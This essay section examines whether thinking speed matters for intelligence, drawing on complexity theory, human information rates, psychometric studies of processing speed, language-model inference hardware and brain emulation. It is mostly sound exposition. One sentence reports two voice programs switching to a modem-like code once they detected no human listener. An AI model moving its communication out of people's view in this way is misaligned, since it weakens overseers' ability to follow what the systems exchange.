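Suppose such a method existed and took exactly *n*² steps. The table compares it with exhaustive search on a computer that does a billion steps per second, and shows the *n*² method on a computer a million times slower.

| Length of proof, *n* | *n*² method, fast computer | *n*² method, slow computer | Exhaustive search, fast computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 0.4 seconds | 1 millisecond |
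| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 3.6 seconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 10 seconds | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | about 10²⁸⁴ years |

The slow computer always takes a million times as long as its fast twin. Exhaustive search beats it on very short proofs, but from *n* = 30 onwards the slow computer finishes first. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, making a computer a million times faster would let it search proofs only 20 symbols longer in the same time, whereas with the *n*² method it could handle proofs a thousand times longer.

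Dennett's slow machine has the first kind of handicap, a constant one, so a rule that excludes exhaustive search because the time it takes grows exponentially would not exclude a slow copy of a human mind. Aaronson explains that complexity theorists avoid small differences, such as *n* steps versus 2*n*, because these depend too much on the details of technology. A factor of a million is large, but it also leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

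Aaronson acknowledges that the theory's definition of efficiency doesn't always match actual speed. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although it would be hopeless in practice, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, although it could be quite fast. Human tasks also have a limited size. So we need a task's deadline, rather than the growth rate, to work out how many seconds an intelligent system may take over a particular question.

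### Whether slowness is the real fault

Another way to exclude exhaustive search is to look at how it works. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, which its programmers composed in advance. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

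An hour's conversation might require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. If we accept this, quick and sensible answers are not enough for intelligence. By the same reasoning, an impossibly fast computer that found proofs by exhaustive search would be no more insightful than an ordinary one running the same search. The search lacks insight because it tries everything blindly, which is also why it is slow.

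Aaronson gives the example of trying to fit 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person compares the two numbers and sees that it is impossible. The standard puzzle-solving programs of 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, would try one arrangement after another without using the fact that there are more pigeons than holes. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on this problem. A person slowed a million times might take two months to compare the numbers, but would still understand why the pigeons can't fit.

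Time limits are still useful as evidence of intelligence. Aaronson reports a common reply to Searle, that a program compact and efficient enough to hold a real conversation would have to represent abstract concepts and have some capacity to learn and reason, because brute force would take too much time or memory. He is reluctant to say that efficiency makes such a program a mind, and Block's machine is a good reason for caution. But a system that handles large problems in feasible time probably has some structure that blind search lacks, whether it runs at human speed or a thousandth of it.

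### The fast side

None of these arguments sets a maximum speed, since a machine that thinks faster than a person meets every deadline the person meets. Dennett considered that electronic systems might run thousands of times faster than any organic one. He doubted that engineers could build an electronic mind, and bet that only an organic brain could run the right program fast enough, but he did not suggest that a machine running thousands of times faster would be too fast to have a mind.

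The same point holds if we put an ordinary person in his slower universe. She would think a hundred times faster than she needed to there. She would wait a long time for each reply but understand it as well as she does here.

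## How fast do people think, and is speed part of their intelligence?

We need a figure for the speed of human thought before we can say that a machine must match it. The best-known recent figure comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers single out one possibility from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The authors told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, so the choice of one string carries about 10 bits.

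### Counting the bits

An expert typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, the calculation is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

One bit per character looks too low, because picking one of 26 letters at random would take 4.7 bits. But English is predictable. If the possible next letters have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in the next letter is the entropy

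H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When one letter has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, the entropy H is 1.5 bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English averages about one bit per character. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Most people are well below the expert's rate. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits per second.

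Slow fingers might explain the low figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that need little movement. In 2023 the speedcuber Tommy Cherry studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in roughly 65 bits, or 12 per second. Other rates they collected include:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | 5 |
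| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | 7 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards (2018 world record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest rates are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is a rough central figure. It also combines the rates of champions with those of ordinary readers and speakers.

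People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

### Disputes over the count

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that the sensory signals behind a decision are most likely part of conscious experience. It adds that complex action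 involves continuous feedback between the senses and the muscles, not just orders from the conscious mind.

Zheng and Meister leave these signals out on purpose. The more finely an observer measures a movement, the more bits it contains, so the total has no natural limit unless some differences are ignored. They count only differences that matter to the task. For example, they count typing "a" instead of "s", but not striking the key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91. This rule is reasonable for conscious tasks, and Sauerbrei accepts their figure for those. But when a person walks over rough ground, small corrections of balance matter to the task, so ignoring them is harder to justify.

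Even for language, estimates of speed depend on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates that speech carries 39 bits per second when measured by sounds and about 13 when measured by words. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gets 190 bits per second by counting eight bits for every character and ignoring the predictability of English. It also puts the limit on what people can consciously report at a few hundred bits per second. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less.

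Zheng and Meister get the figure of a billion bits per second by multiplying the capacity of one colour-sensitive cell in the eye, about 270 bits per second, by six million cells. That counts everything the cells could signal, including much that neighbouring cells repeat, whereas the figure of 10 bits per second counts only what a person uses. The ratio of 100 million is therefore partly a result of measuring the two rates differently, though a large gap would remain under any of these methods.

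A more important limitation for comparing minds is that the rate measures only the choices people make and ignores the thinking behind them. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 32 possible moves. She has produced 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. If she had moved at random after one second, her rate would have been 600 times higher.

People may also think faster than they act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an article about brain-computer implants, points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and its size is an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister doubt that it exists. They call the belief that our inner life is much faster than our speech "the Musk illusion", after Elon Musk's hope that an implant would let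 him communicate faster, and they predict that his brain would still exchange only about 10 bits per second with the machine. The cube and card records support them to some extent, because perception without much movement was not much faster than typing. But those tasks also required people to memorise what they saw, so they do not measure thought on its own.

### What sets the pace

Neurons are slow compared with electronic parts. They signal mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second on average. Each spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same as Zheng and Meister's estimate for the whole person. Low firing rates alone therefore can't explain why a brain with tens of billions of neurons produces so little information per second.

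Signals also take time to travel. A spike moving at 10 metres per second needs 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and the thinnest fibres carry signals several times more slowly. Larger brains have longer paths, yet Jiang reports that the main brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer suggest that a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the extra distance. Buzsáki has also proposed that muscles help set the brain's timing. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles must arrive within similar time windows.

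These delays limit how many steps can follow one another. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made the argument in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, but people recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second has room for

500 ms / 5 ms = 100 steps

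This became known as the 100-step rule. It rules out any account of quick recognition that needs thousands of steps in a row and implies that the brain does much of the work in parallel, with a huge number of neurons active at each step.

Some acts leave time for far fewer steps. *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain* describes an experiment by Holle Kirchner and Simon Thorpe in which people distinguished pictures of animals from other pictures. Their eyes began to move towards the correct picture after as little as 120 milliseconds. Each brain region on the route had only 10 to 20 milliseconds to process the signal and pass it on, enough time for each neuron to fire once or very few times.

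The 100-step rule applies only to acts that take half a second. An hour contains 7,200 half-seconds, which allows 720,000 steps at the same rate. So the rule does not limit how hard a problem a person can solve, but it means that a long chain of dependent steps takes them a long time.

People also seem to make decisions one at a time. In a standard experiment, a person responds to two signals that come close together, perhaps by pressing a key for a tone and naming a colour. Suppose the person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive each signal, 200 to decide and 100 to act, and the colour appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the colour 150 milliseconds after the tone, but doesn't finish deciding about the tone until 300. If the second decision has to wait, the person names the colour at 600 milliseconds, 550 after it appeared instead of the usual 400. Experimenters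 find such delays and call the waiting time the psychological refractory period.

Zheng and Meister see the same pattern in longer tasks. Chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation even though their ears take in all of them. Meister told Scientific American that 1,000 parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would greatly narrow the gap between the senses and behaviour. He called our inability to have them "a deep mystery".

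Zheng and Meister divide the brain in two. The "outer" brain handles the senses and muscles, processing enormous amounts of data in parallel. The "inner" brain combines a few selected bits with goals and memories to decide what to do next. They can explain why the outer brain needs so many neurons, but not why the inner brain does. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Their best guess is that the inner brain's limit comes from evolution. The earliest nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. They admit that this does not explain what enforces the limit in today's brain.

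None of these causes is necessary for intelligence. Spike timing and conduction delays come from the biological material. The one-at-a-time limit may come from the brain's design. If so, a close copy of a human brain would inherit it, but it would restrict how many trains of thought can run at once, not how fast each one runs.

### Where speed fits among human abilities

Psychologists who study intelligence ask how people differ. Hendrycks and colleagues took the components of their AGI score from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. That model grew out of work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn and out of John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), which reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results. Carroll used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

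The model has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering a list of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

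Processing speed here means only how fast a person can do easy tasks. A typical test gives a person two minutes to cross out every symbol that matches a target. Almost anyone could finish it correctly with enough time, so the score depends on pace. Recent versions of the model separate processing speed from reaction and decision speed, which testers measure in fractions of a second on single items, and from the speed of physical movement.

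In this model, speed is part of human intelligence, but it is one of several broad abilities and is distinct from reasoning, so a person can be a slow but excellent reasoner. Carroll also found that tests of speed reflected *g* less strongly than tests of reasoning did.

### Are quicker people more intelligent?

On average, people who are faster at speed tasks score modestly higher on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between intelligence scores and the time people took on speed tasks was −0.24, which is negative because a shorter time goes with a higher score. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person who is faster than average has about a 58% chance of being above average in intelligence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

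Reaction time correlates more strongly with intelligence when the task involves a choice and the sample represents the population. *Reaction times and intelligence differences* (Deary, Der and Ford, 2001) reports results from 900 Scottish adults in their fifties. The correlation was −0.31 when they pressed a key in response to a single signal and −0.49 when they chose among four keys. Many other studies tested university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, which tends to shrink the correlation.

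Unlike reaction time, inspection time excludes the time needed to move a finger. The experimenter briefly shows two vertical lines of different lengths, covers them with another pattern, and asks which was longer. The person can take as long as she likes to answer. Her inspection time is the shortest exposure at which she is still reliably right. In *Meta-analysis of the relationship between intelligence and inspection time*, Grudnik and Kranzler (2001) combined results from more than 4,000 people and found a correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and intelligence. The correlation strengthened to −0.51, an estimate of what ideal data would show, after they corrected for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of ability.

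There are at least two plausible explanations for a correlation of this size. Timothy Salthouse, in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (1996), proposed that slow processing directly harms thought in older people. They may run out of time for the later steps of a task, or they may lose the result of an early step before they need it, like the slowed letter-reader whose memories fade at the old rate. On this account, being quicker makes a person better at reasoning.

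Something else, such as steady attention or general brain health, may instead make people both quicker and better at reasoning. A finding called the "worst performance rule" favours this view. When a person responds to the same kind of signal hundreds of times, her slowest responses usually predict her intelligence score better than her fastest ones. If the basic speed of her brain were the main cause, her fastest responses should predict it at least as well. Occasional lapses of attention would explain the pattern better.

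Experiments can separate the two accounts by making people faster and checking whether they reason better. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers nicotine, which sped up their processing on simple tasks but did not raise their intelligence scores. A single dose of nicotine has a small effect, so a larger increase in speed might still help.

A much bigger trial, reported in *Effects of Cognitive Training Interventions With Older Adults* (Ball, Berch, Helmers and colleagues, 2002), used training instead. It randomly assigned 2,832 people aged 65 to 94 to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to no training. Speed training made 87% of those who received it reliably faster on the speed tests, but the speed-trained group did not improve at reasoning or memory compared with the untrained group. Salthouse's theory would have predicted some improvement if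 the training had sped up their thinking overall. But it may only have taught them the particular visual tasks they practised, so the trial is stronger evidence against the training than against the theory.

### When better thinkers take longer

On hard problems, the usual link between intelligence and speed can reverse. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American study of brain wiring. They found that people with higher intelligence scores answered easy questions faster but hard ones more slowly, and made fewer mistakes.

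To look for a reason, the researchers built computer models of 650 participants' brains, based on scans of each person. Models with more closely synchronised activity between regions took longer to reach a decision because they accumulated evidence for longer. Less synchronised models decided sooner and made more errors. This shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that the participants' brains used it. Part of the reason may simply be that some people guess when a question seems hopeless, and guesses are quick and usually wrong.

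*The Time on Task Effect in Reading and Problem Solving Is Moderated by Task Difficulty and Skill* (Goldhammer et al., 2014) analysed a computer-based test of adults' skills. People who took longer were more often wrong on reading tasks, which skilled adults do largely automatically, but more often right on problem-solving tasks.

In two studies, extra time raised scores on reasoning tests only a little, which suggests that the tests don't mainly measure speed. Bridgeman, Cline and Hessinger (2004), in *Effect of Extra Time on Verbal and Quantitative GRE Scores*, gave some applicants to American graduate schools one and a half times the usual limit on an experimental section. Their scores rose by about 7 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004), in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, gave school-leavers more time per question by removing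 some questions. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. Students who normally scored 400 or less gained nothing, presumably because they could not have solved the remaining questions anyway.

The normal time limits on both tests were already fairly generous, and a tight limit makes speed more important. *The relation of speeded and unspeeded reasoning with mental speed* (Wilhelm and Schulze, 2002) found that speed on simple tasks correlated more strongly with reasoning under time pressure than with reasoning without it. Part of the link between speed and intelligence scores therefore comes from the tests' time limits.

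### From people to machines

All of these correlations describe differences among people, whose brains use the same kinds of cells. The quickest healthy adult might react in half the time of a slow one, but nobody reacts in a thousandth of it. We can't infer from a trend within that narrow range what would happen to a mind that was much faster or slower.

Factor analysis also detects only what varies between people. If everyone processed information at the same rate, no speed factor would appear in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, even if thought were impossible at any other rate. Speed does appear as a factor, which means that people differ in speed and that these differences correlate across tests. It does not show that speed is a necessary part of every intelligent system.

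Comparisons between species are more useful here because species differ much more in ability. If mammals with very different brain sizes have similar brain rhythms, as Jiang reports, then a faster clock is probably not what made people better at reasoning than mice. This suggests that a large gain in intelligence does not require a gain in basic speed. It is weak evidence about whether a faster clock would be possible or useful in a brain made of something else.

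The human pace may instead reflect how our ancestors lived, with dangers and opportunities that changed slowly enough for 10 bits per second to suffice, as Zheng and Meister suggest. The two researchers expect machines to work at much higher rates. They mention that organisers have let programs play people at the computer game StarCraft only after slowing the programs to a rate of action that people can sustain. Xie and Alanwar similarly say that the pace of language suits human listeners. They describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs switched from English to a code of modem-like sounds after detecting that neither was talking to a person.

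Human studies are most useful for explaining why speed sometimes helps. If slow thinkers do worse because early results fade before they can use them, Dennett's slow machine would avoid that problem. If people who score well on hard problems take longer because they weigh more evidence, a machine with the same habits but faster steps could weigh as much evidence in less time.

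## What sets the speed of a mind run on a computer?

Computer chips have much faster parts than brains do. A transistor, one of the billions of tiny switches on a chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. A billion divided by a hundred is ten million, so people often conclude that a machine mind would think millions of times faster than a human one.

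Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more careful version in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a chip needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike:

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

On that assumption, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The 1,000 operations cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how long that computation is, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more operations in a row.

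The estimate is about what physics allows, so a slow chatbot doesn't refute it. But we can't use it to predict how fast a real model runs on a real chip, because a chip needs thousands of clock cycles to produce anything a neural network can use.

### From clock ticks to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) examined the delays on NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most of today's AI models. The A100's clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

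The main operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Even a tiny one takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical large language model has around 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications in sequence. Every token therefore has to wait for 200 of them:

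200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

1 / 0.02 seconds = 50 tokens per second

This estimate is still accurate. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares models on ability, price and speed, the ten highest-ranked entries in early November 2026 generated between 56 and 139 tokens per second.

A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes 100 microseconds, but the chip can do smaller ones faster. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, all of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would produce about 1,100 tokens per second. Most of the chip would then be idle and each token would cost far more, so the rate of 50 tokens per second partly reflects what is economical.

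Erdil also argued that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about as many as NVIDIA's H100 chip. A language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so a brain has the raw capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

That comparison is about throughput, and the brain can't combine its many slow synapses to speed up a single train of thought. In the discussion below the post, Erdil agreed that AIs can think faster than humans. He objected to the factor of ten million and to comparisons that ignore the quality of the thinking, which matters because a small model can write nonsense quickly.

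### A multiplier for every weight

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied to Erdil by proposing to give each weight its own multiplier, much as each connection in the brain has its own synapse. A GPU has far fewer multipliers than a large model has weights, so it has to use each multiplier many times for every token. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, and a model with 175 billion weights would need 310,000 times as many. The engineer calculated that with that many, the model could run one to two million times faster than the brain, assuming the brain takes one or two thousand steps a second.

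A sceptic in the thread answered that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the parts of such a chip could synchronise only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that designers would use thousands of separate, optically linked chips. Signals between the chips would still take time, and nobody in the thread worked out a full design. But even 300,000 steps a second is at least 150 times the engineer's figure for the brain.

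The engineer did not expect anyone to build this machine, because slower hardware that many users share earns more from the same amount of silicon.

The start-up Taalas has since built something similar on a small scale. Its HC1 chip has the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into the circuits, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip takes about 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so each layer takes less than two microseconds, under half the time an A100 needs for its smallest multiplication.

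The HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B or slightly adjusted versions of it, and that model was already old and weak by 2026. The chip is therefore good evidence about the speed of silicon, but little evidence about whether a human-level model could run as fast.

### Memory, sharing and messages

For a large model on ordinary chips, arithmetic usually takes less time than moving numbers around. The weights sit in memory next to the processor, and the processor has to read them again for every token. The rate at which it can read is the memory bandwidth. The 2025 model of inference costs by Erdil gives the time per token on a single chip as whichever of these is longer:

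- time to read the weights = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / memory bandwidth
- time for the arithmetic = (2 × number of weights × number of conversations) / operations per second

Each second, an H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one conversation takes only 0.07 milliseconds per token, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for weights.

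Providers fill the waiting time by batching, or handling many conversations together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every conversation in the batch. In this example, about 300 short conversations can share each read before arithmetic limits the speed. Each user still gets 47 tokens per second, but the chip produces about 14,000 in total, and the cost per token falls about 300-fold.

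Long conversations gain less from batching, because each has its own stored data about the earlier text, which the model must reread for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, this data takes up about 36 billion bytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. An H100 takes about 11 milliseconds to read that much.

Splitting the weights over several chips shortens the reading time, since each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token, and the delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil's simplest formula, with two bytes per weight, gives these results:

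| Number of H100 chips | Time reading weights | Time exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The best number is about 26 chips. Faster memory alone doesn't help much with that many chips. The chip company Groq used memory about 24 times as fast as the H100's, but its service was only two to three times as fast as the best service running on NVIDIA chips.

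Speculative decoding partly gets around the rule that each token must wait for the one before it. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft at once. The large model accepts tokens up to the first one that fails a statistical test, then replaces that one. The test is designed so that the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token.

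If the small model drafts γ tokens and each has a probability α of passing, the average number gained per round is

V = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With γ = 5 and α = 0.8, V is about 3.4. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per check and the small one takes 2 milliseconds per token. A round then takes 30 milliseconds, which is about 9 milliseconds per token instead of 20. This makes the large model more than twice as fast without changing its weights or the quality of its answers.

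### The speeds people can buy

Some chips are designed to speed up inference by reducing these delays. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, so that much more of the data stays on one piece of silicon. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted the company's claim that it could serve Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, at 2,000 tokens per second. Hong reported in DigitalToday in May 2026 that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second.

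OpenAI followed in August 2026 with a service on Cerebras hardware, offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Later that month, Cerebras announced its CS-4 system, which joins three wafers with a delay of two microseconds between them. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) reports Cerebras's figure of more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user of GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller OpenAI model.

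Diffusion language models start with a rough version of a whole response and refine all of it over several rounds, as Opper's *Celeris* describes, so the number of steps need not grow with every extra token. Two such models, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, were the fastest that Artificial Analysis measured. It listed no intelligence score for either, so their speed can't be compared with their ability.

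The table converts some of these rates into words per minute, for comparison with the 240 or so that people read.

| Model | Hardware or service | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Standard | 67 | 3,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Standard | 89 | 4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Standard | 94 | 4,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 |
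| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 |
| Celeris-1 | Standard | 1,581 | 71,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 198,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 765,000 |

Different models differ in ability as well as speed, so the most informative comparisons are between the same model running at different speeds. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-OSS-120B at 204 tokens per second, less than a twentieth of the CS-4 figure. GPT-5.6 Sol uses the same weights at its standard speed and at 14 times that speed, and Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that the faster service loses no quality. Er works for Cerebras and has an interest in saying so, but reading the same weights faster should not make the answers worse.

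Extra speed costs money, partly because a provider has to put fewer conversations in each batch. OpenAI's middle option, Fast mode, runs Sol about 2.5 times as fast as standard for twice the price, according to the software company Appwrite. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, offered the same speed-up at a much higher premium. By Willison's figures, it cost $225 per million output tokens for long prompts, six times the standard rate.

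More capable models also tend to be slower. Larger models need more computation and data movement per token. For models that use all their weights on every token, Erdil found that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. On the leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at up to 235 tokens per second with an intelligence score of 36, while the larger Opus 5.5 ran at 94 and scored 59.

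But size only partly explains a model's speed. Granite 4.2 8B, which has about as many weights as the model inside the Taalas chip, ran at 61 tokens per second, slower than the top-ranked Gemini 4 Carbon. A provider chooses the chips, the batch size and the price, and those choices can easily affect speed more than a large difference in ability does.

### Room for more speed

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by Gwern Branwen, lists many ways to make language models respond faster, which engineers had barely begun to use in 2025. They could merge several layers into one wide layer, use a larger vocabulary so that a program takes fewer tokens, run short chains of thought side by side and keep the best, or cool the chips harder and raise the clock rate. In Branwen's example, a fast Cerebras system took 1.5 seconds to complete a programming task. He would not be surprised if all the improvements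 together reduced that to 10 milliseconds.

That is an informal guess, and the improvements may not combine well. For example, merging layers could make a model less capable, since later layers build on the results of earlier ones. But the figure doesn't affect Branwen's general claim that there is no law of nature by which "a human-level AI has to think at 1 human-second per second".

Energy could be a tighter limit than clock speed. A commenter replying to Erdil roughly calculated that a processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain. The commenter inferred that silicon could run the brain's computations much faster, because engineers usually turn extra power into speed. The inference is shaky, since it assumes that a chip does as much thinking per watt as a brain. An H100 draws 700 watts to do roughly the same estimated number of operations as a brain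 does on 20.

The brain may need so little power partly because it is slow. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong, the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows for sending signals through wiring of that layout. If so, a machine that thinks much faster than a person will probably need more power than a brain does. A data centre can supply more power than an animal can get from its food.

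### Running a copy of a brain

A whole brain emulation would be a harder case for fast thought than a language model, because it has to reproduce the workings of a particular brain and can't skip steps for convenience. Let *F* be the number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity, and *C* the number that the computer does per second. If the computer can use its full power, then

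speed relative to a human = *C* / *F*

*F* depends on how much detail the copy needs. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated *F* for several levels of detail. At the simplest of the three levels below, the computer tracks only which neurons fire and how strongly they are connected. The next level adds the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and the third adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells. The fastest supercomputers now do somewhat more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the table covers a machine that does 10¹⁸ and one 1,000 times as powerful.

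| Level of detail | Operations per simulated second | Speed at 10¹⁸ per second | Speed at 10²¹ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | Human speed | 1,000 times faster |
| Electrical detail | 10²² | 10,000 times slower | 10 times slower |
| Chemical detail | 10²⁵ | 10 million times slower | 10,000 times slower |

At the third level, today's machine would need almost four months to produce one second of thought. At the first level, the more powerful machine would give the emulated person nearly three years of experience in a day. The person, the memories and the abilities could be the same in both cases, if each level captured everything that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level would be detailed enough, though the experts at their workshop leaned towards these three.

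Matching a brain's abilities may take much less computing power than copying its cells. For Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the requirement. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, though nobody knew how to write the software needed.

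A simulated brain needs fast communication as well as raw computing power, because its neurons constantly exchange signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal communication at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second, at or somewhat above what supercomputers managed when the page was written. At the prices of that time, matching that rate would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. These prices are too old to indicate today's costs, but they illustrate why an early emulation might run slowly. If full speed were too expensive, its owner could rent a tenth of the hardware and accept a tenth of the speed.

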